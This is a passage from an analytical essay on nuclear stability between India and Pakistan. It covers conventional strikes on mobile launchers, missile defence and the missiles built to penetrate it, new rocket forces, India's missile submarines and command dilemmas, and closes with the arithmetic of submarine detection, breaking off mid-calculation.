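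A conventional missile can destroy an aircraft in a hangar or block the entrance to a tunnel. It can also destroy a parked launcher if the crew does not move it in time. BrahMos would need more than five minutes to fly 300 kilometres, and a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel over 3 kilometres in that time. The missile would then miss unless it received an updated position in flight.

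Whether India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft depends a lot on whether it strikes before they disperse. Clary and Narang note that the F-16s and Mirage 5s normally operate from four airfields. India could attack all four with conventional missiles, as it attacked more sites than that on 10 May 2025. But in a crisis Pakistan could spread the aircraft across at least 35 long runways, and the Mirages might also be able to use 43 shorter ones. Clary and Narang estimated that India might then need nearly 100 nuclear warheads for the air force alone. Moving aircraft around a single base can also reduce losses. An American study from 1954 found that putting bombers on the perimeter would cut losses from a 40-kiloton explosion from 80 to 22 per cent.

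Underground storage would also make a first strike harder, because India would have to attack every tunnel entrance without knowing whether the tunnel held dozens of launchers or none. Clary and Narang think attacking these sites could use up more warheads than India has.

So India's conventional missiles cannot disarm Pakistan, but they may be more likely than a planned nuclear first strike to start a nuclear crisis. India can use them without breaking its no-first-use pledge, and a long campaign against air bases could lead to the inadvertent escalation that Posen feared in Europe. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of essays in the Texas National Security Review, warns that non-nuclear weapons could limit a state's ability to retaliate and so create incentives for pre-emption.

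South Korea has for almost a decade openly sought the means to attack North Korea's nuclear weapons pre-emptively with conventional missiles (Bowers and Hiim 2024). In August 2024 North Korea celebrated the delivery of 250 nuclear-capable launchers to front-line units. It has other reasons to want them, including American forces in the region, but having so many launchers is also a sensible response to a neighbour that plans to attack them.

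### Acting on the fear

Pakistan has to plan without knowing how well India's software works, so even a boast or a misleading test result could put it under use-or-lose pressure and make it more willing to strike first. Writing for RAND in 2018, when AI tracking of launchers was mostly speculation, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that AI could upset deterrence by 2040, partly because states might believe in capabilities that did not exist.

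The most obvious protection is to disperse launchers early, but launchers leaving their garrisons for safety look the same from above as launchers preparing to fire. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), a study of a Russian weapon, notes that dispersal can be a clear signal meant to stop escalation, but that the other side may interpret it as preparation for an attack.

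Better surveillance makes the problem worse. If India can see the first trucks leaving, it knows it has only a few hours before most of the launchers disappear, and Pakistan knows that India knows this. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could tempt a state to strike before dispersal is complete, even if it could not track the weapons afterwards. An Indian government that would never consider a first strike in normal times might feel it had to decide within hours.

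Dispersal also puts nuclear weapons on public roads in a country where militants have attacked military sites. Clary and Narang consider theft or loss a serious risk. Frequent moves make the weapons harder for India to find but give thieves more chances to take them.

Leaders who fear that an attack will kill them or cut their communications may also give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. If each of 60 crews had a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing by mistake or without good reason during a crisis, the chance of at least one such launch would be about 6 per cent. There is no public evidence that Pakistan has delegated launch authority in this way, and its official position is that the decision rests with the National Command Authority. But each missile strike near the people who would have to order a launch strengthens the argument for delegation.

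A state could also try to secure its ability to retaliate by automating it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that automated retaliation, like the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, strengthens deterrence by ensuring a response even after a crippling first strike. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green suggested in 2019 that states with the least confidence in their second strike would be the most tempted by such systems. Pessimists reply that automation can make mistaken fears worse. *Out of the Loop Again* cites VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike, and links bias in Soviet assessments to the scare of 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

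Building more weapons is slower, but it avoids some of these dangers. If India can destroy 90 per cent of Pakistan's launchers, an increase from 60 to 120 launchers raises the average number that survive from six to 12. India then needs more missiles and better surveillance, which gives Pakistan a reason to build again.

This arms race has been slower than many people feared. In 2018 Clary and Narang put Pakistan's stockpile at 140 to 150 warheads and cited estimates that it might reach as many as 250 by 2025. SIPRI's figure for January 2026 is about 170. India's stockpile grew faster over the same period, from 130 to 140 warheads to about 190, but much of that growth was probably aimed at China. Either Pakistan's planners do not think India is close to being able to disarm them, or they have spent their money on hiding and moving the weapons they already have, which a warhead count would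 not show.

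## Indian missile defence and the missiles built to get past it

If India could shoot down the few Pakistani nuclear missiles that survived a first strike, it could disarm Pakistan without finding every launcher. India has been testing interceptors for twenty years, and Pakistan has been working on missiles that can get past them. Both countries have also been adding conventional missiles since May 2025, and a radar operator may not be able to tell these from nuclear ones.

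### India's layered defences

The Hitavada's *India tests new missile systems* (2026) explains the two layers of India's ballistic missile defence programme. One kind of interceptor meets the incoming missile outside the atmosphere. If it misses, another kind tries to intercept the missile inside the atmosphere, below about 100 kilometres. The upper layer can protect a larger area and leaves time for another shot. But in space a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the interceptor may target the decoy. Inside the atmosphere, air quickly slows the balloon, which makes the warhead easier to identify, but the lower layer has only seconds to intercept it.

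The government's weapons developer, the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), first intercepted a test missile in 2006. In July 2024 the defence ministry said a newer interceptor had shown it could stop missiles with a range of 5,000 kilometres. DRDO carried out three more tests on 10 and 11 June 2026, covering both layers. The ministry said the interceptors had successfully engaged their targets and that India could now engage missiles "up to Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles".

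The ministry did not give the range of the targets, as Pasricha (2026) notes in *India touts new ballistic missile defense prowess after tests*. Range matters because longer-range missiles come down faster. A warhead fired from 2,000 kilometres away arrives at roughly 4 kilometres a second, and one fired from 10,000 kilometres away at about 7. DRDO also did not identify the interceptors, according to Outlook India's *DRDO Completes 3 Ballistic Missile Defence Tests in 2 Days*. Even if all three tests were realistic interceptions, three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that works half the time would pass three tests in a row one time in eight.

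Analysts told Pasricha that India's existing defences are mainly meant to stop short- and medium-range missiles, the kinds Pakistan has. Ajay Lele, of a defence institute in New Delhi, said it was not yet clear when the newly tested systems would enter service.

India also has the Russian S-400, which mainly defends against aircraft and cruise missiles. India ordered five systems in 2018 for $5.43 billion, according to Prokerala's *Russia fulfilling obligations* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India could get its fifth S-400 system from Russia early next year* (2026) reports that the fourth arrived in May or June 2026 and that the fifth may follow early in 2027. India wants five more squadrons, and Senjo M R's *Russia responds to India's S-400 tender for 5 more squadrons* (2026) reports that Moscow has submitted a detailed proposal.

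The S-400's advertised range is up to 400 kilometres against aircraft but only about 60 kilometres against ballistic missiles. Even if one system could protect everything within 60 kilometres, India would need about 290 systems to cover the whole country. India can therefore use the S-400 to protect a few cities and bases from ballistic missiles, but not its whole population.

India's own long-range system, Kusha, is at an earlier stage. It has three interceptors for threats at 150 to 400 kilometres, according to Hindustan Times' *India to test-fire 3 Kusha interceptors as Mission Sudarshan Chakra acquires speed* (2026). In IANS's *Kusha missile test brings India closer to self-reliance and multilayered defence umbrella* (2026), published after the first test, a retired air marshal expects Kusha to join the S-400 in the outermost layer, with shorter-range missiles such as the Akash inside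 it. He also sees a "limited offensive role" for Kusha, stopping enemies before they launch their weapons. Deployed near the border, Kusha could threaten Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft as they left their bases to disperse, so even a defensive system can add to Pakistan's fear of a first strike.

Sudarshan Chakra, which Prime Minister Modi announced in August 2025, is the plan to combine these defences by 2035. It would connect the S-400, Kusha, Akash and the ballistic missile interceptors in one network, according to *S-400, कुशा और आकाश*, an article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran. Lele told Pasricha that the June tests "could be a starting point for that project", so a national shield is still some way off.

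### Missiles meant to get past them

Pakistan's most direct response is the Ababeel, a medium-range ballistic missile designed to carry several nuclear warheads and release each toward its own target. Such warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). Pakistan's military said in 2017 that it had developed the Ababeel so that its missiles could survive the missile defences appearing in the region. Kristensen and Korda count only a few successful tests, more than six years apart, and mention unconfirmed reports of a failure in August 2025. They think Pakistan had probably not deployed the missile by January 2026.

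The conventional Fatah series has developed faster. The Fatah-1 has a range of up to 140 kilometres and the Fatah-2 between 250 and 400, according to Al Jazeera's *Why has Pakistan launched a new rocket command after India conflict?*. Pakistan fired both in May 2025, causing little visible damage to Indian bases. In September 2025 it launched the Fatah-4, a low-flying cruise missile with a range of 750 kilometres, and an extended version followed in early October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan successfully test-fires extended-range Fatah-2 hypersonic ballistic missile* (2026).

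Pakistan's army tested an extended-range Fatah-2 on 13 October 2026. Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan Army test-fires Hypersonic Fatah-2 ER Ballistic Missile* (2026) reports the military's claim that the missile's "unique trajectory and manoeuvrability features" would defeat missile defences. On 18 November the army tested the Fatah-3, a supersonic cruise missile that it said had long range and "high precision", according to Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan Army launches Fatah-3 Supersonic Cruise Missile* (2026). Neither announcement gave a range or a CEP, or mentioned any attempt to intercept the missile.

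The word "hypersonic" usually means faster than five times the speed of sound. An ordinary ballistic missile flying 400 kilometres already meets this definition, because it needs a speed of about 2 kilometres a second. Kristensen and Korda explain that the advanced types differ because they can manoeuvre much better at such speeds and change course in mid-flight. They list India, but not Pakistan, among the countries developing nuclear-capable missiles of this kind.

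India's BrahMos has the best record of any missile in this contest because India used it successfully in May 2025. Kristensen and Korda describe the Agni-V, a longer-range nuclear missile, as recently fielded and cite a March 2024 test of it that reportedly involved several re-entry vehicles.

| System | Official claim | Publicly known performance |
|---|---|---|
| Indian ballistic missile defence | Can engage missiles up to intercontinental range | Successful tests, according to India; target ranges in June 2026 undisclosed |
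| Kusha | Long-range defence against aircraft and missiles | First test in 2026 |
| Ababeel | Carries several warheads | A few successful tests and perhaps one failure |
| Extended-range Fatah-2 | Precise and able to defeat missile defences | One announced test, with no figures |
| Fatah-3 | Long-range, precise and supersonic | One announced launch, with no figures |
| BrahMos | Fast and precise | Hits on Pakistani bases in May 2025; interception rate unknown |
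| Agni-V | Carries several warheads | A test with several re-entry vehicles in 2024 |

### How a missile gets through

The simplest way to get past a missile defence is to fire more missiles than it has interceptors ready to engage. If India has 40 interceptors ready and fires two at each incoming missile, it can engage 20 missiles. A 21st Pakistani missile, even one of an old design, would face no interceptors.

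Decoys do the same thing more cheaply. Suppose Pakistan fires two warheads and eight balloons that Indian radars cannot tell apart from them, and India has four interceptors, enough to fire two at each warhead. If India has to choose two of the ten objects at random, its chance of picking both warheads is 1 in 45.

A missile can evade an interceptor by manoeuvring, because the interceptor flies toward the point where the defender expects the missile to be. A missile that pulls sideways at five times the force of gravity for two seconds moves about 100 metres off its expected path. The interceptor then has to turn as well, and it may lack the time or the control to catch up. Manoeuvring also slows the missile and can make it less accurate, so a missile that evades interceptors well may miss a target as small as a hangar.

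Cruise missiles depend more on flying low, which keeps them below the radar horizon for most of the journey. But at 900 kilometres an hour, a typical speed for a cruise missile, the Fatah-4 would take 50 minutes to fly 750 kilometres, and an airborne radar or a fighter might find it on the way. The BrahMos and the Fatah-3 are fast enough to avoid much of that problem, but they burn more fuel, and they get hotter, which makes them easier for infrared sensors to detect.

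A mixed attack makes the defender handle all of this at once. For a target 200 kilometres away, a planner could launch slow drones 67 minutes before impact, and BrahMos-type and ballistic missiles less than four minutes before. The drones would distract radar crews and draw interceptors just before the missiles arrive, as India's did in May 2025. The launch times are easy to calculate, but adjusting the plan after the defender has shot down half the drones is much harder.

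### Ten missiles or two

Suppose India fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying it. Both miss with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 9 per cent of missiles leak through. If n missiles arrive and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one reaches its target is

1 − 0.91ⁿ.

For ten missiles this is 61 per cent. If India has struck first and only two Pakistani missiles survive, it is 17 per cent.

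| | Each interceptor has a 0.7 kill chance | Each interceptor has a 0.3 kill chance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missiles that leak through | 9% | 49% |
| Chance that at least one of ten arrives | 61% | 99.9% |
| Chance that at least one of two survivors arrives | 17% | 74% |

Missile defence alarms a state that fears a first strike because it works best against the few missiles that survive one. If Pakistan fired 60 missiles, India would need 120 interceptors, and about five missiles would still get through on average. No Indian leader could rely on that defence in a full nuclear attack. But if only two Pakistani missiles survived an Indian first strike, the same defence would stop both five times out of six. It would therefore help India most in a war that India started, and Pakistan's planners will notice this even if India built it purely for protection.

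A 17 per cent chance of losing a city would still deter most leaders, unless they already expected an attack and were comparing the risk from two surviving missiles with the risk from 60. Pakistan can make the same comparison, and may decide to fire early, while it still has enough missiles to overwhelm the defence.

Better penetration can reverse this. If manoeuvres and decoys cut each interceptor's chance of a kill to 0.3, two surviving missiles have a 74 per cent chance of getting at least one through. India then gains much less by striking first, and Pakistan has less need to launch early.

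But Pakistan could also use the same technology in a surprise attack. If it fired ten missiles at an Indian missile-defence radar, the chance of at least one getting through would be 61 per cent in the first case, and success would be almost certain in the second. Without the radar, India may be unable to guide its interceptors against later missiles. Pakistan might attack the radar with conventional Fatah missiles only to protect its next conventional raid, but India could reasonably take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, just as Pakistan could have taken India's strike on Nur Khan.

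Assuming that interceptors fail independently overstates the defence's effectiveness. If a radar fault or an unfamiliar decoy makes both interceptors miss together, the second adds no protection, and the leakage is 30 per cent instead of 9. There would then be a 51 per cent chance that at least one of two surviving missiles gets through. If the fault affects the entire defence, there would be a 30 per cent chance that both arrive.

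### Several warheads on one missile

If each of the two surviving missiles carries three warheads and releases them before India can intercept it, India faces six targets. Against the better interceptors, this raises the chance that at least one warhead arrives from 17 to 43 per cent, which is the argument for the Ababeel as a retaliatory weapon.

Putting three warheads on each launcher has a drawback on the ground, because an attacker can destroy all three by hitting one truck. Suppose Pakistan has 60 warheads and India has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher. On average six warheads survive, whether Pakistan puts them on 60 launchers or on 20. But the chance that India destroys everything rises from 0.2 per cent with 60 launchers to 12 per cent with 20. Pakistan would do best to add warheads without cutting launchers, but that would require more money and more plutonium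 or highly enriched uranium.

Kristensen and Korda note that specialists widely regard MIRVs as one of the most destabilising developments in nuclear strategy. In their example, one missile with several warheads can destroy missiles in up to ten silos, which pushes the other side to launch first. Their example applies less directly to Pakistan, whose launchers are mobile, though one such missile could hit several garrisons before the launchers left.

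MIRVs also weaken Rajagopalan's argument that India had too few missiles for a disarming strike. With three warheads on each, 58 missiles could replace the 174 in his higher estimate. But they would carry 174 of the roughly 190 warheads India now has, leaving very few for its aircraft and submarines. India would have to build many more warheads and MIRV-capable missiles before Pakistan had good reason to treat the Agni-V as a disarming weapon.

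### An expensive race

In an arms race, the defender usually has to spend more on interceptors than the attacker spends on getting past them. In the example, firing two interceptors at each missile lets 9 per cent of missiles through. If Pakistan's improvements cut each interceptor's chance of destroying a missile from 0.7 to 0.3, India needs seven interceptors per missile to bring that share back below 9 per cent. Against 60 missiles, India would need 420 interceptors instead of 120.

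India may struggle to produce so many. Rana (2026) argues in *Missiles for a long war* that making advanced missiles at a sustained rate is harder than designing and testing them. The director of a Delhi research group estimates in IANS's article that Kusha will cost half as much as similar imports. Even at half the price, India would pay more in total if it needed three and a half times as many.

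China makes the arms race between India and Pakistan harder to stop. It put several warheads on its DF-5B missile in 2014 and on the DF-41 in 2020, so India can justify both the Agni-V and better defences without mentioning Pakistan. Pakistan then has to respond to whatever India builds. According to Kristensen and Korda, nuclear-armed states modernise their arsenals perhaps mainly to preserve their second-strike capability against a rival's better weapons and defences.

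### Where AI comes in

The best-documented use of AI in this contest is the Indian army's wind forecasting in May 2025, which improves accuracy but does not help a missile get past an interceptor.

Many of the remaining claims are promotional. In announcing its new Fatah missiles, Pakistan cited "advanced navigation", which could refer to satellite and inertial navigation, and did not mention AI. An article in The Express Tribune claims that satellites guide Pakistan's missiles in real time and let them hit mobile targets. Pakistan has not publicly demonstrated that it can track a moving Indian launcher and redirect a missile in flight.

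Matching a camera image to a stored picture also does not require machine learning. American Tomahawk missiles did it in the Gulf War of 1991. Modern image recognition helps more when the target has moved, or when smoke or new buildings have changed the view. In Ukraine, both sides have used it in small drones to keep tracking a target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. A missile travelling at 1 kilometre a second has far less time to correct a mistake, so success with drones does not show that the same software would work in a BrahMos or a Fatah.

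During an attack, software could plausibly reassign the remaining drones and missiles as the defender shoots some down. The defender's software could also learn to tell warheads from decoys by small differences in how they spin, cool or slow down, but as with launchers on the ground, India would have few examples of Pakistan's best decoys to train it on.

Even small gains from AI would matter. If AI raised each interceptor's kill chance from 0.7 to 0.8, the chance that at least one of two surviving missiles gets through would fall from 17 to 8 per cent. If AI instead helped the missiles and cut the kill chance to 0.5, it would rise to 44 per cent. Neither government is likely to know its own odds very well before a war, and each may plan for the worst case.

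### Rockets under separate command

Pakistan's prime minister announced the Army Rocket Force Command on 13 August 2025, three months after the fighting. Pakistan has not disclosed the force's size or structure, according to Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan's Army Rocket Force* (2025), but has said it will focus on conventional missiles. The Strategic Plans Division keeps the nuclear missiles. The Diplomat (2025) reports that the new force will answer to army headquarters rather than the National Command Authority, and that its headquarters will be at a different site from the nuclear command centres.

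India is considering a similar "rocket-cum-missile" force, which General Upendra Dwivedi, then the army chief, called the need of the hour in January 2026 (ThePrint, *India looking at raising 'rocket-cum-missile' force*, 2026). It would probably combine Pinaka rockets, Pralay ballistic missiles and the BrahMos (The Week, *India plans rocket missile force*, 2026). Sivan (2026), writing for an Indian military research centre, describes long-range precision strike as a decisive instrument of conventional deterrence.

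Pakistani writers say that the separate force raises the nuclear threshold. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan's new deterrence equation* presents the force as a way to balance India's larger army without relying too heavily on nuclear weapons. The stability model supports the claim about the threshold. In the earlier example, a conventional loss of 40 cut the threshold for striking first from 0.8 to 0.67. If conventional missiles halve that loss, the threshold rises to 0.75.

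In *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (2026), Zamir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador, says that Pakistan kept its Babar and Shaheen missiles out of the 2025 fighting because it assigns them to nuclear missions, and that it built a separate conventional force for the same reason. He complains that India used the BrahMos, which he regards as a nuclear delivery system. He is right that Pakistan's choice carried less risk of a conventional strike being misread as a nuclear one, if India can tell Pakistan's conventional missiles from its nuclear ones.

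Radar can measure a missile's speed and path, but it can't identify the warhead or the chain of command behind the launch. Because Pakistan also has short-range nuclear missiles, an Indian officer would have to guess whether an incoming missile was a conventional Fatah. Separate bases would help India distinguish the two forces before a launch if its satellites could see which base a launcher came from, but they would help much less once the launchers had dispersed. Pakistan's conventional and nuclear chains of command also meet at the top, because the army chief controls the rocket force and sits on the National Command Authority.

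Short warning times make guessing worse. Akram puts the reaction time between India and Pakistan at three minutes. He does not explain the figure, but a BrahMos flies about 170 kilometres in that time, so it is realistic for targets near the border. He also argues that AI-assisted target selection put both countries on an "escalation elevator" in 2025, a claim that goes beyond the evidence from that crisis.

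Critics fear that the new forces will bring missiles into a crisis sooner. *Pakistan's Answer to India's "New Normal"*, published by the Pakistani defence news site Quwa, describes the rocket force as built for pre-emptive strikes. A writer in EurAsian Times worries that it could leave India no room to fight below the nuclear level, so that war turns nuclear earlier. This argument is less convincing, because India could respond to a conventional missile with one of its own. Pre-emption is the more serious concern, because if each side thinks the other's rocket launchers are easy to destroy before they fire, each has a reason to fire first, even when neither wants a nuclear war.

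Pakistan's commander, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakaria, made this argument about India at a security conference in Singapore in May 2026. *India's Rocket Force* (Fogat, 2026) quotes him as saying that his force existed to deter war, but that India's rocket divisions and advanced missiles compressed decision-making "dangerously". Indian planners could make the same argument about Pakistan's Fatah series.

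Both sides of this debate can be partly right, because a rocket force can make each missile exchange less likely to turn nuclear while making exchanges more common. Suppose, for illustration, that it cuts the chance of nuclear escalation in an exchange from 2 to 1 per cent but makes exchanges three times as frequent. The overall danger then rises by half. Halving the chance per exchange reduces the overall danger only if exchanges become less than twice as frequent. There has been one such exchange so far, which is too little evidence to estimate either effect. But India has since promised to strike again after any terrorist attack, and Pakistan has built a command for striking back, so more frequent exchanges seem likely.

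India has not decided who would control its force. Dwivedi said the choice was between the army, the defence ministry and the Chief of Defence Staff, according to SP's MAI, an Indian military magazine. Pakistan will probably care more about which missiles India includes. A force built around the BrahMos would leave Pakistani radar crews with the same question they faced in May 2025, whoever commanded it.

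## India's missile submarines and the move to mounted warheads

A nuclear-armed submarine that stays hidden can retaliate even after an attacker has destroyed every launcher on land. India has worked on such submarines since the 1980s and now has three. To retaliate promptly, they have to carry missiles with warheads already fitted, a practice India has long been thought to avoid on land.

### SIPRI's estimate

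Kristensen and Korda assess, with "considerable uncertainty", that as of January 2026 India may have started occasionally deploying about 12 warheads on one of its missile submarines. They list its other 178 warheads as stored, whereas a year earlier they listed all of India's warheads as stored. SIPRI's yearbook press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), uses equally cautious wording and groups India with China, which may have about 34 warheads deployed.

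The estimate is based on how India packages its missiles and on its submarine patrols. Nobody outside the programme has publicly confirmed that any warheads are on board, and India's government has not commented on the figure. The estimate of twelve may assume one full load for INS Arihant, India's first missile submarine, which can carry twelve short-range missiles.

India may have sent submarines to sea with mounted warheads earlier than SIPRI's count suggests. In November 2018 Prime Minister Modi announced that Arihant had returned from its first deterrence patrol. Peri (2026), in *The Coming of Age of India's Nuclear Triad*, infers that the submarine carried nuclear-tipped missiles. *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?*, published in India's World, cites an unnamed former admiral who told The Wire the same thing.

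### From separate storage to sealed canisters

After India's 1998 tests, the analyst Ashley Tellis described its arsenal as a "recessed deterrent". India stored its warheads separately from its missiles. To launch, officials would have had to release the warheads, move them to the missiles, fit them and check them. This made an accidental or unauthorised launch very unlikely. It also made India's no-first-use pledge somewhat more credible, because a force that needs assembly is badly suited to a surprise attack.

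A sealed canister removes some of those steps. It protects the missile from heat, dust and damp, and serves as its launch tube. Crews can move the canister by road and fire from it without handling the missile. Opening the canister to insert a warhead would defeat much of its purpose, so a canister intended for quick use probably has the warhead inside from the start. Narang made this argument about the Agni-V, which India's weapons developer had advertised as launchable "from anywhere at anytime".

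But India could also store unarmed missiles in canisters, and SIPRI counts no warheads as deployed on Indian land-based missiles. Submarine patrols are stronger evidence of mounted warheads, because a submarine that had to return to port for its warheads during a crisis would give up its hiding place. A rival could then attack it at the pier or take the loading as preparation for war. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) notes that keeping warheads on missiles in peacetime would depart from previous Indian policy.

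### Three submarines and one missile in service

| Submarine | Entered service | Launch tubes | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arihant | 2016 | 4 | Up to 12 K-15s, range about 700 km |
| Arighaat | 2024 | 4 | K-4, range 3,500 km, still in testing |
| Aridhaman | April 2026 | 8 | K-4, still in testing |
| Fourth boat, reportedly Arisudan | Expected 2027 | 8 | K-4, still in testing |

Peri considers three submarines enough to keep one always on patrol, with the other two in maintenance or transit. The Strategist's *With its third SSBN, India edges closer to continuous at-sea deterrence* is more cautious. Britain and France each have four missile submarines, with one in overhaul at any time. Even so, maintenance delays have stretched British patrols from about 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days recently. If one of India's three goes into a long refit, the other two will have to share all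 the patrols.

The missiles are a bigger problem. Arighaat has test-launched the K-4 twice, most recently in December 2025, but Kristensen and Korda think the missile needs more tests and may enter service in 2027. Peri writes that the submarines currently carry K-15s, but according to Kristensen and Korda, India has test-launched the K-15 only from Arihant. If only Arihant can use the K-15, only one of India's three missile submarines has a missile ready for war.

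The K-15 also has a short range. Arihant could threaten Karachi and other parts of southern Pakistan only from the Arabian Sea, and it could not reach Lahore or Islamabad, which are more than 1,000 kilometres from the nearest sea. It could not reach any major Chinese city from the Bay of Bengal, where India's submarines are based. A 12-warhead patrol today therefore adds little to what India's land-based missiles can already do.

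India plans a new class of much larger submarines, the S5, which the navy chief, Admiral Krishna Swaminathan, confirmed on 2 December 2026. Nagaland Post's *India to build new-gen indigenous nuclear submarines* (2026) puts the S5's displacement at about 13,000 tonnes, roughly twice Arihant's. Hindustan Times' *New S5-class subs a tech leap for India* (2026) reports that the navy has approval for two. Swaminathan declined to give a date for the fourth boat.

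### Pakistan's plans at sea

Pakistan has no nuclear weapons at sea yet. Rehman notes in *Murky Waters* that Pakistan opened a Naval Strategic Force Command headquarters in 2012, three years after India launched Arihant, and said it would develop its own sea-based deterrent. The planned weapon is the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of 450 kilometres, which SIPRI tentatively expects to be deployed in 2027. Fired from a submarine offshore, the missile could reach Mumbai but not Delhi, which is more than 800 kilometres from the sea.

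The first of Pakistan's eight Hangor-class submarines reached Karachi on 11 June 2026. Radio Pakistan's *First Hangor Class submarine PNS/M Hangor arrives in Karachi* (2026) covered the welcoming ceremony. Pakistan ordered the diesel-electric attack submarines from China in 2015. *Pakistan welcomes submarine at Karachi Port* (Hussain, 2026) reports that China is building four and the Karachi shipyard the other four. No public evidence shows that any Hangor-class boat carries the Babur-3.

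If Pakistan does arm them this way, India will have trouble distinguishing a submarine with torpedoes from one with nuclear missiles. An Indian frigate protecting merchant ships could sink part of Pakistan's nuclear force by mistake. This would be the kind of inadvertent escalation Posen feared, and it would be hard to prevent because navies sink submarines without checking what weapons they carry.

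### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver pointed out that leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when they order their use and never work otherwise. Most measures that help with one of these goals make the other harder to achieve.

Suppose one officer controls a submarine's missiles. To use invented figures, on a given patrol the officer has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching without an order and a 2 per cent chance of failing to launch when ordered. The submarine could instead carry two such officers whose failures are independent.

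| Who can launch | Launch without an order | No launch when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two officers, both needed | 0.0001% | 4% |
| Two officers, either one enough | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Requiring both officers cuts the risk of an unauthorised launch a thousandfold but doubles the risk of failure. The thousandfold reduction is probably overstated, because two officers in the same submarine who receive the same misleading message may make the same mistake.

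A lock that opens only with a code from shore would protect against both. But if an attacker destroyed the headquarters and its transmitters before anyone sent the code, the surviving submarine could not use its weapons. India has not said publicly how it deals with this risk on its submarines.

Sea water makes the problem worse because it absorbs radio waves. Navies use very low frequencies to reach submarines, but even at about 18 kilohertz a signal loses nearly two-thirds of its strength every two metres, leaving only about one forty-thousandth at a depth of 20 metres. A submarine therefore has to come close to the surface or trail a long antenna there, and it can receive only short, slow messages. It avoids replying because a transmission could reveal its position. If the messages stop, the crew cannot easily tell whether a transmitter has broken down or the government has been destroyed.

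Singh (2026), in *Practice Makes Deterrence*, thinks India has put too much weight on "never". He blames civilian leaders who distrust the armed forces, and argues that India would waste its three submarines if it did not fit the warheads before peacetime patrols. He recommends backup communications, and better vetting and training for crews. British submarines reportedly carry letters from the prime minister to be opened in extreme circumstances. Singh thinks India can do without such letters, because it is large enough to hide many weapons on land and does not plan to strike first.

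A writer in The Express Tribune worries about the opposite risk, that missile submarines put India's weapons beyond the centralised civilian control that covers its land-based missiles. Singh's proposals would reduce that control further, but his case for them is fairly strong as long as the crew's only job is to retaliate. His case would be much weaker if India wanted its submarines to be able to strike quickly in a crisis.

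### Custody of Pakistan's short-range weapons

Pakistan also keeps its warheads apart from their launchers. Its officials have said for years that the weapons have code locks and that no single person can arm one, although outsiders have not been able to check this. In peacetime, these arrangements prioritise preventing accidental or unauthorised use over readiness to launch.

In a crisis, Pakistan would face the dilemma with far more units to control. Kristensen and Korda count 24 launchers for the Nasr, which has a range of 70 kilometres, and another 26 for two other missiles with ranges of 200 and 300 kilometres. These 50 launchers make up about 40 per cent of Pakistan's land-based nuclear launchers. To use the Nasr against an advancing Indian force, Pakistan would have to move warheads from storage to batteries near the fighting.

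Pakistan would then have to decide when to release the codes. If it released them early, junior officers under attack would have usable nuclear weapons. If it waited, jamming or a strike on a headquarters could prevent the codes from arriving. The batteries would also be within range of Indian artillery and missiles, which would create use-or-lose pressure that a hidden submarine does not.

Under India's arrangement, one well-trained crew looks after about a dozen warheads for weeks in fairly calm conditions. Pakistan would need dozens of units to look after warheads for a few days in the middle of a war. India therefore runs a small risk all the time, while Pakistan's risk is close to zero until a crisis, when it could rise very quickly. Mobile launchers for longer-range missiles raise similar problems but can stay further from the border.

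### How navies find submarines

All of this assumes that submarines can stay hidden, but some analysts expect AI and cheap underwater drones to make the sea "transparent". In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that this would probably happen by the 2050s. The critics of Lieber and Press were more sceptical, at least about American submarines.

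Navies mostly find submarines by listening. Pumps, turbines and propellers make sound, which weakens as it travels. A simplified version of the sonar equation says that a listener detects the submarine when

source level − transmission loss − background noise + processing gain ≥ 0.

All four terms are in decibels. An increase of 20 decibels means ten times the sound pressure, and an increase of 6 means about twice. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss over r metres is 20 × log₁₀(r).

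Suppose a fairly noisy submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, the background noise is 66 decibels, and a sonar gains 20 decibels by combining many microphones. The sonar can then detect the submarine until its sound has weakened by 74 decibels, which gives a range of 5 kilometres. If machine learning adds 6 decibels, the range doubles to 10 kilometres. If the submarine is 20 decibels quieter, the range falls to 500 metres, or 1 kilometre with machine learning.

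Machine-learning signal processing can plausibly provide gains of this size in some conditions. The software converts sound into a plot of frequency against time, then searches it for faint, steady lines from machinery that a tired operator might overlook. It can also combine weak signals from several sensors. But it has to be trained on recordings. The Bay of Bengal is also full of fishing boats and merchant ships, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

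Other ways of finding submarines have tighter limits. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Radar barely penetrates sea water. Satellites can photograph submarines in port or on the surface, which helps show when a patrol starts.

### Searching the Bay of Bengal

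Indian submarines may be easier to find than American ones. The American Trident missile has a range of more than 12,000 kilometres, so the submarines that carry it can hide in much of two oceans. Singh notes that Beijing is about 3,200 kilometres from the northernmost part of the Bay of Bengal, so a submarine with K-4 missiles could threaten it only from there. By a rough map calculation, the part of the Bay within 3,500 kilometres of Beijing covers about 250,000 square kilometres, or a ninth of the total.

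Suppose China sends 100 underwater drones, each moving at 5 kilometres an hour. With a detection range of r kilometres, one drone covers 2 × r × 120 square kilometres a day. If the drones search at random, the chance that they detect a submarine at least once in a day is

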